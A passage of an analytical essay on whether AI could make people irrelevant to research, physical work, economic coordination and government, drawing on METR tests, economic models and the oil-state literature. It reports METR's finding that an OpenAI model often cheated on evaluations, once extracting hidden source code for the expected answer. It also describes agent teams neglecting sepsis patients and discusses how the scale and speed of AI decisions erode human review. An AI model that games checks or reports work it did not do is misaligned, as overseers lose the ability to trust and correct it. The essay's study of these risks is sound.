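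Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, and a laboratory needs both kinds of work. Somebody had also already chosen and described the tasks, so the results provide little evidence about whether the agents could have run the research programme.

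AI is still expensive as a substitute for researchers. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or around $600,000 over a working year. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day. In the terms of Restrepo's model, replacing a researcher still takes a great deal of compute.

In June, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was probably unable to carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks fully and reliably. The model had solved some tasks that no earlier public model had solved, but on an open-ended task it chose poor measures of success to pursue.

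### Physical work

If AI took over every office job, people would still have to lay cables and unblock drains. The most relevant recent test of robots took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed and put them in the right containers, succeeding 96% of the time. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November (Parada, 2026), controlled the robot's arms and hands, while a second model kept track of the job.

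The chief executive of the company that makes the robot said its performance improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and fell only slightly on the real lines, according to 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026). That is encouraging, because robots have often worked well in the laboratory and badly outside it. However, DeepMind didn't disclose how long the task lasted, how many trials it ran or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). At one attempt a minute, a 96% success rate would mean 19 failures for somebody to deal with in an eight-hour shift.

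The trial didn't include maintenance. A repairer has to work out why a machine has stopped, reach the faulty part, perhaps in a space that wasn't designed for anyone to work in, and improvise if the right spare isn't available. A robot's performance at sorting brackets is poor evidence of whether it could do this work. A robot workforce that couldn't repair its own factories would need people indefinitely.

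### Judgement and conduct

Much of the work of managers and officials is deciding under uncertainty. Forecasting contests, such as those on the platform Metaculus, compare AI systems with people on one part of this work, but the contestants are given the questions, and each question eventually has a clear answer. A minister also has to notice which questions matter, and may never learn whether a decision was right. METR's November tests included work closer to this. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason for these weak results is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check its answers, and checking is easy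 in mathematics and coding but hard when the task is choosing a research direction.

Unsupervised agents must also be honest about what they have done. In June METR (2026) found that an OpenAI model cheated so often that the estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously tested with the same software.

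METR thinks that the prompts in a test can influence how often a model cheats, so the same model might behave better or worse in ordinary work. If an agent cheated in 1% of jobs, a million jobs a day would include 10,000 fraudulent ones. Fraudulent jobs do more damage than admitted failures because they look finished. An agent that reports a repair it never made defeats the inspections that would otherwise compensate for unreliable work. For now, this gives people who can tell a real repair from a fake one a reason to stay involved.

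### Could AI keep itself running?

The withdrawal test also applies to the electricity AI runs on. If everyone stopped working tomorrow, most data centres would probably lose power within days. Their backup generators usually hold enough fuel for a day or two, and the grid depends on people to balance supply and demand, keep gas flowing to power stations and repair the lines. Some hydroelectric dams and solar farms might keep generating for longer.

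Without people to maintain them, AI processors would keep working for longer than their electricity supply. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta training run on 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors. In 54 days the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and processor problems caused 58.7% of them. Software handled nearly all the interruptions without significant help from staff. If each processor problem had permanently destroyed a processor, which is certainly too pessimistic, the cluster would have lost roughly 10% of its processors a year, and half would still have been working after six years.

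Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. Chipmakers also need very pure quartz for the crucibles in which they melt silicon, and most of it comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped those mines in September 2024. An AI industrial base would have to run this whole supply network or find substitutes for the parts it couldn't run.

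Engineers have studied a small version of the problem. In 1980 a NASA summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, sketched a 100-tonne factory for the Moon that would build a copy of itself in about a year. The study's central concept was closure, the fraction of its own parts that a factory can make, and it considered 90% to 96% by mass achievable. The rest, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, would come from Earth.

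At 96% closure by mass, each tonne of imported parts supports 25 tonnes of factory. If the shipments stop, the factory stops growing and eventually wears out. Mass is also a misleading measure of dependence, because the parts that engineers found hardest to make on the Moon were light, as are the chips that AI depends on above all. An AI economy with 96% closure could therefore still fail if people stopped supplying the remaining 4%.

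*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, gives more optimistic estimates for factories on Earth. At first, AI would direct human workers, which Hadshar and Davidson think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace those workers. They estimate that, with today's physical technology, the robots and their factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. This assumes that AI already does all the cognitive work, including the engineering needed to close the remaining gaps.

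During the first of these stages, AI systems would still need people to carry out their instructions. Technicians, for example, might fit whatever parts an AI system specified through an earpiece. Together they could stop production, but none of them would decide what to build, and their work would help make them unnecessary.

### How soon?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to take over AI research very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

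Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues derived dates from these estimates in several ways.

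| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Keep only those runs of their earlier model that fit METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend recent gains in AI's skill at choosing experiments in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI adds to their output | Mid-2028 |

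The rows draw on similar evidence about recent progress, much of it from one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If the bottom of METR's range is right, AI has sped up progress by less than a quarter, and a date in 2027 is much harder to defend. Three months earlier, an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of its model. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they doubt that these would change their broad conclusions.

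The forecast also assumes that nothing else will start to hold research back. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no such bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that the automation of AI research now looks closer, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed rules out the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without extra compute, but the next doubling may be harder because there may eventually be too few chips to test all the good ideas for experiments.

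Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI is progressing more slowly than benchmarks suggest. Naam compares estimates of the longest task AI can complete 80% of the time, using benchmark trends and what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. (The similarity to METR's 27 hours, which is for 50% success, is a coincidence.) Naam calculates that the benchmark estimate is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about twelve and nine minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

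This argument assumes that dependable success on everyday tasks determines how soon AI can replace researchers, and that the slow growth of those months will continue. Both assumptions are debatable. Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If one task in five had no solution, even a perfect researcher could complete at most 80% of them. Staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Anthropic, which published less data, may be ahead.

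Still, Naam's evidence comes from real work, and it fits the gap METR found between tidy and messy tasks. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job AI can do unsupervised. But the evidence gives less support to the idea that human researchers will remain necessary for long, because success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months.

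In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the economic effects of AI will take decades to appear, because organisations have to learn how to use it and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. Their timetable assumes that existing organisations, run by people, set the pace, but new companies built around AI from the start might move faster.

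The fastest of these forecasts covers only office work. If AI could do all of that work by the start of 2028, and there were then a million robots capable of general physical labour, doubling in number every year as Hadshar and Davidson's estimate implies, there would be 128 million robots by the end of 2034. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to run the mines, power stations and chip plants that AI depends on. AI might shorten the doubling time, and shortages of materials might lengthen it, but until robots could do that work, people could still shut down the data centres through a general strike.

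## Coordination without human intermediaries

Even if robots ran every mine and factory, something would have to coordinate them, for example by deciding which mine supplied which factory. Coordination consists almost entirely of handling information, so AI could take it over well before robots can repair a power station.

Building a block of flats takes thousands of people, most of whom never meet. Someone has to find out what the site needs and who has it, match the builder with suppliers, agree on prices, enforce the agreements, and direct the large organisations that do the work. This coordination has required people because much of the necessary knowledge existed only in their heads, and nothing else could negotiate, judge whether a job was good enough or give sensible orders.

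Software already coordinates some work without human intermediaries. Food-delivery platforms such as DoorDash use AI for scheduling, matching, rating and routing, and Brookings' *Workforce ecosystems and AI* argues that they couldn't organise work this way without it. Couriers have no human dispatcher, but customers still decide what to order, so people can determine the result of a process even when software coordinates it.

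### Hayek's person on the spot

The classic argument that coordination needs many human decision-makers comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Hayek was answering Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued that a well-informed planning board could direct an entire economy. Hayek's argument has five steps.

1. If one mind knew everybody's wants, skills and resources, finding the best use for them would be a matter of calculation.
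2. No mind knows all this. One person knows of a ship that is about to sail half empty, another of surplus stock in a warehouse.
3. Much of this knowledge can't travel. Some is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't put it into words, and some is out of date before it reaches a central office.
4. The people on the spot therefore have to make the decisions.
5. They also need to know how their choices affect everyone else, and prices give them enough of that information. When tin becomes scarce its price rises, and its users economise without having to know which mine has closed.

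In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reconsider these steps on the assumption that AI can do all human cognitive work, and they dispute the third. Digitisation gives distant managers access to local records. A shopkeeper might once have been the only person who knew which customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now find that out from its till records. Machine learning can use recordings of experts at work to extract know-how they can't put into words. Some useful knowledge was never in anyone's head, such as the patterns that indicate a fraudulent payment.

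Hayek's other obstacle was the limit on how much information one mind can process. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second, whereas by 2025 AI models could take in between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages at once.

### When head office should own the ovens

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this as a headquarters and its local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its branches. Everyone chooses how much effort to put in, knowing that they will later bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns the branch's ovens could leave and still earn something, and so has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If headquarters owns all the ovens, it can run the branches as a whole, which makes everyone's effort more productive.

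Let λ be the factor by which joint control raises the value of extra effort, and α the fraction of that effort's value, before any gain from joint control, that a manager could realise without headquarters. With two branches, central ownership is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, joint control has to raise the value of effort by more than 60%. But if only the managers can have the local knowledge, they should own the ovens however large λ is, because an oven is useless to headquarters without somebody who knows the neighbourhood. This is Hayek's conclusion. Once AI lets headquarters have that knowledge, the inequality applies again.

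Processing capacity matters in a similar way. If there are N branches and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For a chain of 100 branches with α at 0.2, this gives the following thresholds.

| Branches headquarters can keep track of | Central ownership is better if λ exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

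Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries, less freedom for local managers and much more centralised decision-making across the economy. This doesn't vindicate Lange and Lerner, because the model has no prices or competing firms and so can't show that a planning board would outperform a market.

The evidence they collect fits the prediction but mostly predates modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," its co-founder explained. The four largest US retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But market share is poor evidence about who makes the decisions, and Mrs. Fields reduced its shop managers to passing on instructions while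 its founders kept control of the plan. When Anthropic let an AI model make every key decision for a small shop in 2025, the shop failed to make a profit.

Some factors also favour local decisions. AI does worse in rare situations on which it has little data. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. This delay is a reason to put a decision-maker near the event, but that decision-maker could be another AI system. Hayek showed why decisions should be dispersed, but they had to be dispersed among people only because nobody else was there to make them.

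Unlike other local knowledge, human preferences are facts about people themselves, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that machines may never learn them perfectly. An economy that served people would therefore have to keep finding out what they want, but one that mostly served machines would have little use for that information.

### Firms, markets and cheap bargaining

Ronald Coase argued in "The Nature of the Firm" (1937) that people work for firms, even though prices coordinate well, because using a market is costly. A buyer has to find a seller, haggle, write a contract and check that the seller honours it. An employer avoids repeating all this by hiring people who agree to follow instructions within limits. A firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it on the market.

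Suppose a furniture maker can produce a batch of hinges for $100 plus $10 of supervision, or buy one for $95 plus $20 of searching and bargaining. It makes its own, because that costs $110 rather than $115. If AI cuts supervision to $5 and searching and bargaining to $2, buying becomes cheaper, at $97 against $105. But if AI cuts supervision to $1 and searching and bargaining only to $10, the firm should still make its own, at $101 against $105. Cheap AI could therefore break firms up or enlarge them, depending on how much it lowers each cost.

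In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) explain in slides for the same paper that this is mainly because many of these costs are the wages of people who search and negotiate. But agents can also congest markets, for instance by each applying for every job because applying costs nothing, and can make prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall.

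Human influence depends less on the size of firms than it might seem, because one giant AI-managed company and a market of a million small AI traders could both run without human buyers, brokers or middle managers. Horton and colleagues assume that people will still have wants and will use markets to satisfy them. If so, people could stop bargaining and still decide what their agents bargain for. Enforcing deals is also harder to hand over to AI than bargaining. An agent can detect a missed payment instantly, but seizing a defaulter's warehouse takes courts and bailiffs.

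### Networkers and caretakers

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Roger Myerson, an economist who shared the 2007 Nobel prize, asks whose jobs are at risk. He starts from a division between workers that became obvious during the Covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home because they received, processed and sent information. "Caretakers" had to go out to look after something local in person. Networkers included many of the well-paid people who guide decisions in large organisations.

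Anything a networker does remotely has digital inputs and outputs, so a developer with enough examples of expert work could in principle train an AI model to do it. Myerson contrasts this with the 19th century, when motors replaced muscle but electric communication made human brains more useful by letting people manage things at a distance. This created a large literate middle class in the 20th century, which may have helped democracy to spread. AI could push people back from networking into caretaking. It would also make administration cheaper, leading to larger organisations directed by fewer people, so Myerson wants to strengthen local political institutions.

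An organisation with 10,000 front-line workers and one manager for every ten people at every level would have 1,111 managers. If AI let each manager handle 100 people, it would need only 101.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models firms as hierarchies in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and more knowledgeable people handle the exceptions. In the model, AI that can only advise benefits the least knowledgeable most, while AI that can act by itself mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, which gives firms a reason to prefer it even though many of their employees would be better off with AI that only advises.

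Myerson's test shows which jobs AI could reach, but a job that can be done from home isn't necessarily easy to automate. OpenAI's researchers work almost entirely on computers, yet the company's agents still fail at many of their tasks. Myerson's prediction also doesn't amount to causal irrelevance, because caretakers could still strike and the few remaining directors would have more influence than ever. For humans to become irrelevant, those directors would also have to do no more than pass on AI's decisions.

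### A million decisions an hour

Human intermediaries could become impractical if AI systems make decisions much faster than people can check them. Suppose a company wants a person to check every decision its AI systems make, and each check takes five minutes. One reviewer can check 12 decisions an hour, so 1,000 decisions an hour would require 84 reviewers, and a million would require about 83,000. To check a million decisions an hour around the clock, the company would need about 350,000 reviewers working 40-hour weeks.

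If a person paid $40 an hour spends five minutes reviewing a transaction, the review costs $3.33. That is negligible for a mortgage but more than the full price of a $2 purchase. Companies that check every transaction will also be slower than their competitors, and this competitive pressure drives Critch and Russell's "production web" scenario.

A reviewer who has five minutes to check an AI system's decision can read two or three pages at 250 words a minute, but the system may have based that decision on a thousand pages. A reviewer who can't examine the reasons for a decision has little choice but to approve it.

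The company could instead check a random 1% of the million decisions, which takes 834 reviewers and leaves 990,000 decisions an hour unreviewed. A single disastrous decision would have a 99% chance of going unreviewed. But if a particular mistake affected one decision in a thousand, the sample would include about ten examples an hour, and the reviewers could have the rule behind it changed. Asking an AI system to pick out the most doubtful cases might catch more mistakes, but it would let that system determine what people see.

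High speed is therefore more certain to exclude people from individual decisions than from setting the rules that govern them. Legislators can affect every tax return by changing the tax rate, without reading each one. Similarly, people who set the rules can pass the steering test without making any of the million decisions themselves, provided they understand what the rules do and have time to change them before the damage is done.

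### How well do AI agents coordinate?

Recent experiments give reasons to doubt that AI systems would work well together, as the argument has so far assumed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each made up of a project manager and eight programmers running on the same model. In one task, they were told to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible, because catching that many cases in the test would have cost at least $1,445 per patient.

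Teams of agents sacrificed more patients to save money than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the teams' programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower than for single agents. With two weaker models, the gap was five points or less. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would miss dying patients, or fix it when they did notice.

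Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, a single agent's advantage averaged 24 points. It fell to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviours account statistically for 84% of the gap. The explanation worked less well on a second task, building a news recommender, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety and have the project manager write a safety specification. All the models were versions of Claude, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

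*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) stud​ies agents that work for different people and have to share something. It compares one coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each user has a separate agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the team's agents could communicate.

| What the users shared | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents |
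| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for releasing software | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar, with details arriving over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, a group order or booking, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent placing the order had nearly always received the request, but often completed the purchase before reading it. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four to 16 agents, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

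Copies of a model may also coordinate poorly because they reason alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups of nine agents left capacity unused when they all had the same information. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the loss, but giving them all the same number did not help in the same way. The scattered knowledge Hayek described is an advantage here, because people who know different things are less likely to all make the same choice.

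These results show that good agents don't automatically make a good organisation, but they give little reason to think that coordination will keep depending on people. Neither the sepsis study nor *Worse Together* compared AI teams with human ones, which also overlook messages and leave problems to somebody else. The remedies also worked without a person in the team. With better instructions, the clinic's separate Opus 5 agents reached 95% across all scenarios, compared with 84% for the coordinator. People wrote those instructions, but an AI system might learn to write them too. The results in which one coordinator did best even support Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument for centralisation.

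### AI as a social technology

A different objection is that AI isn't the kind of thing that could replace people in running society. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a large model condenses an enormous body of human writing. On this view, AI reorganises relations among people, and treating the model as an agent is a mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application, for example, would be dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

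If AI only ever connects people with one another, people can't become irrelevant, because society would consist of nobody else. But the earlier applicants wrote their letters in the past, and a society could run on the writings of people who are dead or no longer influence it. Models may need a constant supply of new human writing to stay useful. People would then pass the withdrawal test, but they might still have no say in what the models did with their writing.

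Irrelevance also does not require AI to be an agent in any deep sense. A network of trading programs without beliefs or desires could run an economy that no longer responded to human choices. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view to Farrell and colleagues and calls some AI systems a fourth actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises. It bases this on what the systems do, leaving aside whether they are conscious. Neither description shows how much human choices still matter.

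Farrell and colleagues concede that artificial agents could in principle learn about the world and form new goals, though in March 2025 they thought such systems were a long way off. AI can now act by itself for far longer than it could then, which weakens any argument that relies on its inability to do so.

Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a stronger argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Large organisations pursue aims that cannot be measured on a common scale, such as winning a war and supplying civilians, so there is no correct answer for a computer to find. People at every level coordinate mostly by adjusting to one another as they work out what to give up. Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI can do much to assemble knowledge scattered across an organisation, which was Hayek's problem. But any summary leaves something out, and models that perform well on average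 are prone to miss the unusual case that should have changed the plan.

This is a good reason to want people involved in such choices, but organisations may not need them, because an AI system can make a choice that has no correct answer. The agents in the sepsis experiment had to weigh lives against money, and every team that finished its program had decided how to do so.

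## Governments that no longer need their citizens

A state that can't function without human officials, soldiers and taxpayers has to keep enough of them cooperative, even if it holds no elections. Workers whom no firm needs can still vote, but a government that no longer relied on people in these roles could ignore the result as easily as an automated factory could ignore a strike.

### Why states have needed people

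The sociologist Charles Tilly traced this dependence through a thousand years of European wars in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). Rulers needed men and money to fight, and the people who had them could bargain, often winning rights, parliaments and eventually public services in return. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi argued that no state can afford to force everyone to pay tax. Most people pay because they believe the state keeps its side of the bargain and others are paying too, though those who don't pay risk punishment. Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance.

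Kulveit and colleagues add that even totalitarian rulers need people to staff their police, and that these people may refuse an order or let a coup succeed. Officials also use some discretion when they apply the law, such as when a benefits clerk overlooks a missed deadline.

States that depended on their people have not always treated them better. In Tilly's own account, Russian rulers needed peasants for their armies and responded by tying them to the land. Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite on the origins of public education, found in 2022 that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience. A state that needs people has a reason to keep them useful, but this may or may not involve giving them a say in government.

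### What AI would have to replace

Taxes are the easiest part of this dependence to measure. Individual income taxes bring in about half of US federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third and the corporate income tax about a tenth. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a state could raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

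(1 − k) / (1 + ε(1 − k)).

Here k is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable income from work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, but only 1% when capital receives 99%. No government is near the second case, but one that reached it would have to tax AI profits or consumption. Consumption taxes would still depend on people's spending, but if people lived on state payments, the state would only be collecting its own money back.

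AI would have to fight and patrol without people who might refuse orders before it could replace soldiers and police. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, but people steered the machines by remote control, and both armies remained short of infantry. Remote operators can refuse orders as soldiers can, but if one operator can direct many machines, a commander needs fewer people to agree.

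Officials have a different kind of leverage. Myerson (2024) argues in *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* that a large state needs a cadre of officials who expect national leaders to reward them for putting the state above their local connections. Leaders who break their promises to these officials risk losing control of the provinces. An AI system that collected taxes or issued permits would not need to be promised rewards. It would have to be dependable, though, and on long tasks current AI agents still leave too many errors uncorrected and sometimes cheat.

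People's willingness to obey the law matters less when the state can see what they do. The US tax agency estimates that taxpayers fail to report about 1% of wages, which employers report to the agency and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports. Information therefore already secures much of the compliance that Levi attributed to trust. AI could extend this kind of enforcement to other laws by reading records and camera footage that no police force has the staff to examine.

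A state would have to escape nearly all of these needs before its citizens lost their leverage. One that funded itself from AI profits but still relied on a conscript army would have to keep conscripts and their families reasonably content. But the leverage belongs mainly to the people the state still needs, so if the army shrank to a few thousand technicians, the state could satisfy them and neglect everyone else.

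Pensioners are a good counterexample to this argument because they evidently keep their influence without being useful. They do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group, largely because they vote. But pensioners live among people who are useful, who love them and who expect to grow old themselves, so we can't infer from their example whether votes would still count if AI replaced officials and soldiers.

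### Oil states as a test

Some states have already reduced their dependence on taxpayers. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets its income largely from abroad, usually from oil, which takes little local labour to produce. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as a precedent for governments funded by AI revenue. People who pay no tax have less reason to watch how the government spends, and rulers can use the money to buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

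Michael Ross's "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over periods reaching back to 1800 and found that, in general, a country did not become more authoritarian as its resource income grew. This suggests that oil countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons.

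Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears from about the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil has little effect on a country's politics until the government collects the profit.

Two smaller studies avoid some of the problems of comparing whole countries. In Brazil, federal transfers to towns jump when the population passes certain thresholds. Fernanda Brollo and co-authors (2013) compared towns on either side of these thresholds and found that larger transfers led to more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. In Laura Paler's 2013 experiment in Indonesia, people led to think about the taxes they paid were more willing to monitor the local budget than people led to think about windfall income. Giving people more information about spending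 narrowed the gap. So money that doesn't come from local taxpayers seems to weaken accountability, though not inevitably.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. Its government puts its oil income in a fund, spends about 3% of the fund's value in a typical year and still taxes Norwegians heavily. But an established democracy can still fail in a country with oil, as Venezuela's did after working from 1958.

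Irwin and colleagues claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil income pays for public jobs and services. Saudi citizens are fairly prosperous but have almost no formal say in national policy, so the country is a better example of lost influence than of poverty.

Comparing AI to oil understates the danger of AI in one respect. Oil revenue replaces taxes, but even the richest oil state still needs people to serve in its army and run its ministries. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large income from oil, but not that it would survive the automation of its officials and soldiers as well.

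The comparison may exaggerate the danger in other respects. Oil fields usually belong to the state, whereas AI profits now go mostly to private companies, in which many citizens own shares through their pension funds. A government that taxed those shareholders would still be taxing its citizens. Companies can also build their new data centres abroad, so the government might have to bargain with a few of them, much as the kings Tilly describes bargained with bankers.

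### Formal and effective authority

Even if the law leaves every decision to people, they may stop determining what is decided. In "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled the difference between formal authority, which is the legal right to decide, and real authority, which is actual control over what is decided and comes mainly from knowing more than others.

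In a simple version, a minister has formal authority and an adviser makes proposals. With probability E, the minister understands the options and chooses their own favourite. Otherwise the minister relies on the adviser. With probability e, the adviser understands the options and proposes their own favourite, which the minister accepts because choosing blindly could be disastrous. If neither understands them, nothing happens. The adviser therefore has effective authority with probability (1 − E)e.

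Let c be the probability that the adviser and the minister favour the same option. The minister gets the result they want with probability E + (1 − E)ec. The table compares a human adviser with an AI adviser that knows far more, in a ministry that has cut its own expert staff. In both cases c is 0.9.

| | Human adviser | AI adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minister understands the options (E) | 60% | 10% |
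| Adviser understands the options (e) | 50% | 95% |
| Minister determines the decision | 60% | 10% |
| Adviser determines the decision | 20% | 86% |
| Nothing happens | 20% | 4% |
| Minister gets the result they want | 78% | 87% |

The minister has lost most of their effective authority, but no one needed to coerce them, because they get better results with the AI adviser's help than without it.

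The model also explains why expertise would decline. Each percentage point added to E improves the minister's chance of the preferred result by 1 − ec points. That is 0.55 points with the human adviser but only about 0.15 with the AI adviser, so studying the options, or paying staff to do so, is worth much less. If c later fell to 0.5 because the AI system or the minister's aims had changed, the minister would get the preferred result only 53% of the time, and by then the ministry might have nobody left with the expertise to notice.

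Some evidence of such a decline comes from outside government. Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study compared the two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so other causes may have contributed.

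*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes the end of this process, in which representatives still ratify recommendations but can no longer contest them. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, its staff get less practice. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to challenge decisions. These figures are based on the model's assumptions, not on data from real institutions.

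Through a series of ordinary steps, officials can end up passing on an AI system's decisions instead of making their own. They ask the system for advice, then for a first draft, and after approving a hundred good drafts they stop reading closely. Eventually, they have to give a written explanation only when they reject a draft.

AI could also raise E. A minister could ask a second system to criticise the first one's draft or explain it in plain language. This would help only if the second system didn't share the first one's errors, which is doubtful if both are copies of the same model. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise.

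### AI in public office

The most famous AI official is Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented in September 2025 as the world's first AI minister. It began that January as a chatbot on the government's online portal. According to Firstpost, Rama said responsibility for awarding public tenders would pass step by step from the ministries to the AI platform. Fortune (2025) reported that parliament approved the cabinet's programme with 82 votes out of 140 while the opposition boycotted.

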